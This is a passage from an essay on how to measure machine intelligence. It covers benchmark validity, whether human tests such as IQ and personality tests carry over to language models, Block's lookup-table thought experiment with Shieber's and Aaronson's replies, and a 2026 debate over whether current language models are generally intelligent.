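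The method was about 88% accurate at predicting whether leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, would answer individual questions correctly. That accuracy is less impressive if the model gets most questions right, since always predicting success for a model that scores 80% would be right 80% of the time. A harder test is to predict results on a kind of task or a whole benchmark that was not used to fit the predictor. Forecasts were less accurate in these cases, but the scales also had their clearest advantage over methods that relied on the wording of the question.

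This is better evidence of validity than most benchmarks have, because the forecasts could have been wrong. But the new tasks were still questions with short, checkable answers, so the successful forecasts do not show that the same scales would predict whether a model can run a project for a month or learn an unfamiliar game.

ARC-AGI-3 needs a similar check. Its designers could choose pairs of models that do equally well on other benchmarks but differ on ARC-AGI-3, then predict that the higher scorer in each pair will learn a new kind of work faster. If it usually did, the games would be measuring something that other benchmarks don't. If not, users could ignore the score when choosing between models.

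### Do human tests keep their meaning for machines?

Measurement invariance requires that two test-takers with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a person and a language model reason equally well and would each solve 12 of a test's 20 puzzles if all were unfamiliar. If the model has read the solutions to five of the other eight, it will score 17. The test is then biased in the model's favour, just as an English vocabulary test is biased against someone who grew up speaking Finnish.

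Writing new items removes the memorised answers but not the other differences between people and language models. Many IQ tests, for example, ask people to repeat a list of digits backwards. This is hard for a person, who has to remember the digits after the examiner has spoken them. A language model still has them in its context, so its task is closer to copying from a page. A perfect score would therefore be little evidence about the model's working memory as psychologists understand it.

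Vocabulary questions also measure something different in language models than in people. They measure human intelligence adequately because people who grow up in similar surroundings hear many of the same words, and those who learn more readily pick up more of them. A language model's training data contains nearly every word in print many times over, so a large vocabulary mainly reflects that data. Krakauer notes that Ilić and Gignac took this into account when interpreting their general factor. They concluded that language models' scores show achievement, which resembles stored knowledge, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence.

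An IQ score raises a further problem, because it compares a person with others of the same age. An IQ of 130 puts someone above about 98% of them. A machine has no age group, and the evidence that links IQ scores to success in school or at work comes entirely from people. A model that gets as many items right as a person with an IQ of 130 may therefore not do as well as that person in a job.

Personality questionnaires are a clear case of a human test that fails to carry over to language models. Such questionnaires include opposite statements so that a habit of agreeing will cancel out. Dorner, Sühr and colleagues (2023), in *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*, found that language models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Their answers still produce a total score, but it doesn't describe a personality in the human sense.

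ConceptARC shows something similar for reasoning. People found the clean-up puzzles, which involve removing stray marks from a pattern, the easiest of the 16 groups and solved 89% of them. They solved 61% of the counting puzzles, one of their hardest groups. When o3 received the grids as numbers, it solved 47% of the clean-up puzzles and 80% of the counting ones. It also did better on counting when it received images, so the number format cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers point out that a counting puzzle usually needs only a small output grid, while a clean-up puzzle requires the solver to reproduce the whole picture without an error.

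A tester can look for such reversals before comparing total scores. If people and machines find different items hard, which of them scores higher can depend on the mix of items. On a test of only these counting puzzles, o3 would score 19 points higher than people, but on a test of only the clean-up puzzles, it would score 42 points lower.

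## Could a system pass every behavioural test and still not be intelligent?

New test items can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut eventually gives a wrong answer. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that never gives a wrong answer yet has "the intelligence of a toaster". He used it to argue that intelligence can't simply be a matter of what a system does or could do. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else.

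### Block's machine

Block first improved the definition he wanted to attack. He left out the judge in Turing's game, who may be gullible or may reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd. Under the improved definition, intelligence in conversation is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. A paralysed person keeps this capacity, and so does a clever person who pretends to be stupid.

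The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, because people can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour and English has a limited number of words. Block imagines a very large team listing every such conversation in which one party always makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what his imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line.

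The argument has two premises:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything a judge types during the hour.
2. The machine only looks up and copies replies, so it is not intelligent.

If both are true, being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies. Block calls this conclusion psychologism.

Block argues that the second premise does not rule out intelligence in every program that people design. If his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun for that conversation. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could make a pun that nobody had thought of, and would deserve the credit for it. Drew McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), argues that a fair version of the example must not rely on thinking beings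 to act out all the replies. Block's Aunt Bertha example breaks this rule because an intelligent person produced each answer in advance.

Testers could keep the length of the test secret, so the team would not know how much to prepare. Block answers that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a 500-year test, and that the team could prepare for any given length. He also extends the example beyond typing to a robot whose eyes work like digital cameras. The robot can receive only a finite number of pictures in an hour, so it could look up its movements in the same way.

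### The size of the table

The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, as an admitted guess, that 10^15 of them make sense. A test of 100 sentences then allows 10^1500 conversations. A more economical table would store a single reply to each series of remarks by the judge, who types half of the sentences. Each further remark multiplies the number of stored replies by 10^15:

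| Remarks by the judge | Stored replies | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 | Would fit in a large data centre |
| 4 | 10^60 | More than the number of atoms in the Earth |
| 8 | 10^120 | About the number of bits the universe can hold |
| 50 | 10^750 | Block's hour-long test |

Block did not think the table's size mattered, because he was attacking a definition, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition even if nobody could ever build it. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the table could fit inside a human head. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, replies that physics limits how much information any region of space can hold, however finely matter divides. The figure of 10^120 bits comes from that limit.

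### Why a system that passes is probably not a table

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle. His reply concerns machines that could exist in this universe, and it has two steps.

The first step goes from a sample of conversations to a general capacity. If someone throws many darts at random at a board and 75% land in a red area, the red area probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, suppose a judge picks k conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine handles more than 75% of them sensibly. If it could handle only half of all possible conversations, the chance of such a good result would be less than

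e^(−k/16)

where e is about 2.718. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

The second step is to infer the machine's size from this capacity. A table that covers even half of all possible conversations is nearly as large as one that covers them all. Shieber generously allowed the universe 10^200 bits and found that such a table would run out after about 140 words, less than a minute of speech. With 10^1200 bits, it would last about 800 words. His later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also accounts for the time communication takes, and his summary in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at a few seconds. A machine that keeps passing longer tests must therefore do something other than look up whole conversations.

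Shieber compares this to an interactive proof, a method in computer science in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. The chance of error is small and shrinks with more questions. But the proof convinces only someone who knows that the questions were unpredictable, so a transcript of a brilliant conversation would not convince a reader who suspects that the judge and the developer agreed on the topics beforehand.

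Real judges favour some questions over others. Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in most games, so a machine with stored replies to likely small talk and a few tricks might do well. A published test needs only a small table of stored answers, and the harness that replays people's moves on the public ARC-AGI-3 games is a working version of Block's machine. The argument from size therefore supports tests with open-ended or private content, but not tests whose items the developer already knows.

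A small machine can also pass without intelligence. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once and sends each judge's messages to the other, so both judges are talking to a person. In a similar example from Block, a man plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Testers can prevent this by cutting the system off from outside help. Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails, and leaves open whether some other argument shows that an unintelligent system could pass.

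The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses a bolder reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. To explain how a compact program could do as well, we would have to suppose it contains representations of abstract concepts, abilities to learn and reason, and much else we expect to find in a mind. Aaronson finds the reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, because it implies that one of two systems with identical answers could be conscious and intelligent, and the other neither, just because the first is compact.

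Tim Maudlin, in the comments at Daily Nous, draws the opposite lesson from language models. He says they prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. He assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

### Evidence without a definition

Shieber explains the disagreement with two comparisons. Opponents of Turing's test think intelligence is like a cold. A boy can cough and stay in bed without having one, because a cold is the infection, not the coughing. Supporters think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. If someone has spoken perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say he is only pretending to be fluent.

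Block's argument counts against the second view, but behaviour can still be evidence of intelligence, just as coughing is good evidence of a cold without being the cold itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Shieber quotes, thought Turing's test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and complained that philosophers wasted their time on imaginary counterexamples. Chen and colleagues' argument from how people judge one another supports him, because we normally have no stronger evidence than behaviour that other people are intelligent.

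Block points out that nobody can seriously believe that someone recorded all his replies and put them in his brain. But somebody may have done something like that with a machine.

Suppose that, before a test, a system is equally likely to be intelligent or not, and that an intelligent system would pass 90% of the time. If an unintelligent system would pass only once in 1,000 attempts, a pass makes the odds 900 to 1 in favour of intelligence. But if a developer has prepared an unintelligent system well enough to pass 45% of the time, the odds after a pass are only 2 to 1.

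### Does measuring efficiency exclude the table?

Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency seems to exclude Block's machine. Its table contains the entire solution before the test begins, so the machine scores zero, like the prepared learner in the earlier example.

However, a tester could not discover this from the table's answers. Each stored reply depends on everything that has happened so far, so the team can write in mistakes followed by improvement, and a large enough table could reproduce any learning curve that a learner could produce. If a judge teaches it ten invented words, the machine might give the right meanings for three in the first round and nine in the second, because the team has stored a branch for every set of words the judge could invent. It could perform at chance on the first trial of each of Harlow's problems and choose correctly on the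 second. In an unfamiliar game, it could appear to explore, then finish in fewer moves than any person.

Such a table would again be too large to build in practice. An ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells in up to 16 colours, which allows about 10^4932 different screens, so a table for every conceivable game would be impossible even if it covered only the opening screens. But a table for a few known games is easy to build. To measure efficiency, testers therefore need either training records that show what the developer prepared for or new tasks that nobody could have anticipated.

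This brings Chollet close to Block, who held that a definition of intelligence must refer to how behaviour came about if it is to separate a machine's own intelligence from its programmers'. Block considered a revised definition that allows only methods that avoid an exponential explosion of search. He replied that adding this condition concedes his point, because it concerns what happens inside the machine. A limit on priors and experience also goes beyond behaviour during the test, because it concerns the machine's history. Skill-acquisition efficiency is therefore not a purely behavioural criterion, even though testers estimate it mainly from behaviour.

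### Are language models already generally intelligent?

The same issues divide researchers over current systems. The comment by Chen and colleagues, which *Nature* published in February 2026, relies on three premises:

1. General intelligence is ability across many fields, with reasonable depth in each, at the level of an individual person.
2. Conversation and problem-solving are good evidence of this ability in machines, as they are in people.
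3. Current language models do well enough in enough fields.

In their comment, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, according to Johnson's account published by the University of California. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that it is unfair to require the third of machines when we don't require it of people.

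They do not require autonomy either. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Block's table also fits that description, so the oracle shows that intelligence does not need autonomy only if its answers have already convinced us that it is intelligent.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject the first premise. They argue that artificial general intelligence originally meant robust and flexible competence, including reliable performance under unfamiliar conditions and autonomous pursuit of goals. They also reject the third premise by that standard, because they say models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to set up tasks and correct mistakes. Some of these claims need new tests, since the exchange began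 seven months before GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. But no score can refute the requirement of autonomy, because it is a decision about what the term means.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' appeal to history is also weak. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts only the rewards an agent obtains and does not require the agent to choose its own goals. The definition is also purely behavioural, and they criticise behavioural definitions elsewhere in the same essay.

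Commenters at Daily Nous also dispute the first premise. Will Conner suggests that a generally intelligent system must apply knowledge from one field in another and form new goals in new situations. Elisa Freschi objects that a child learns a language from far less data than a model needs, and that the comparison of fast and slow chess masters does not explain this difference. Daniel Story notices a tension in the comment, which starts from the idea of a system that can do almost every cognitive task a human can but then dismisses the demand for a body as bias towards humans. If human tasks set the standard, it is hard to exclude control of a body without further argument.

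### What would evidence about inner workings add?

In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the second premise, that the same behaviour is equally good evidence in people and machines. He argues that nobody fully understands how human minds work, whereas engineers built language models to predict text, and that this known mechanism explains what the models do without crediting them with intelligence. He would accept that a machine is generally intelligent only if it showed behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

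This standard is too strict. A machine whose designers fully understood its workings could never meet it, whatever it did. If neuroscientists completely explained the human brain, people would fail it too. Text prediction also does not fully explain the models' success. Engineers trained the models to predict text, but knowing this reveals little about how a model solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, one of the comment's four writers, told Johnson that researchers "do not understand why we were successful".

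Quattrociocchi and colleagues give a more concrete reason to look beyond the final answer. In one study, language models and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models stayed confident. The researchers found this difference by examining the models' responses more closely, so it gives good reason to improve behavioural tests but little reason to study the models' internal workings.

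When two mechanisms have given the same answers on every test so far, we need evidence about their inner workings to tell them apart. If engineers opened a machine and found Aunt Bertha's conversations stored inside, they would know that it was not working out its answers. In less extreme cases, they might learn whether a model had retrieved a stored solution or applied a general method, and so predict whether it could solve a problem nobody had tried.

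*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the claim of Chen and colleagues to functionalism, the theory that defines mental states by their causes and effects. But functionalists can also deny that Block's machine is intelligent, because their theory considers how internal states affect one another, and the machine's table has almost none of the internal states that produce a person's replies.

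Looking inside a system can more easily show that it is not intelligent than that it is. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude prejudice to call them unintelligent. He claims only that certain processes, such as looking up replies, do not amount to intelligence, and he admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" of processing that does. Until somebody can, a researcher who finds unfamiliar processes inside a language model cannot tell from their unfamiliarity alone whether the model is more like the Martians or a lookup table.
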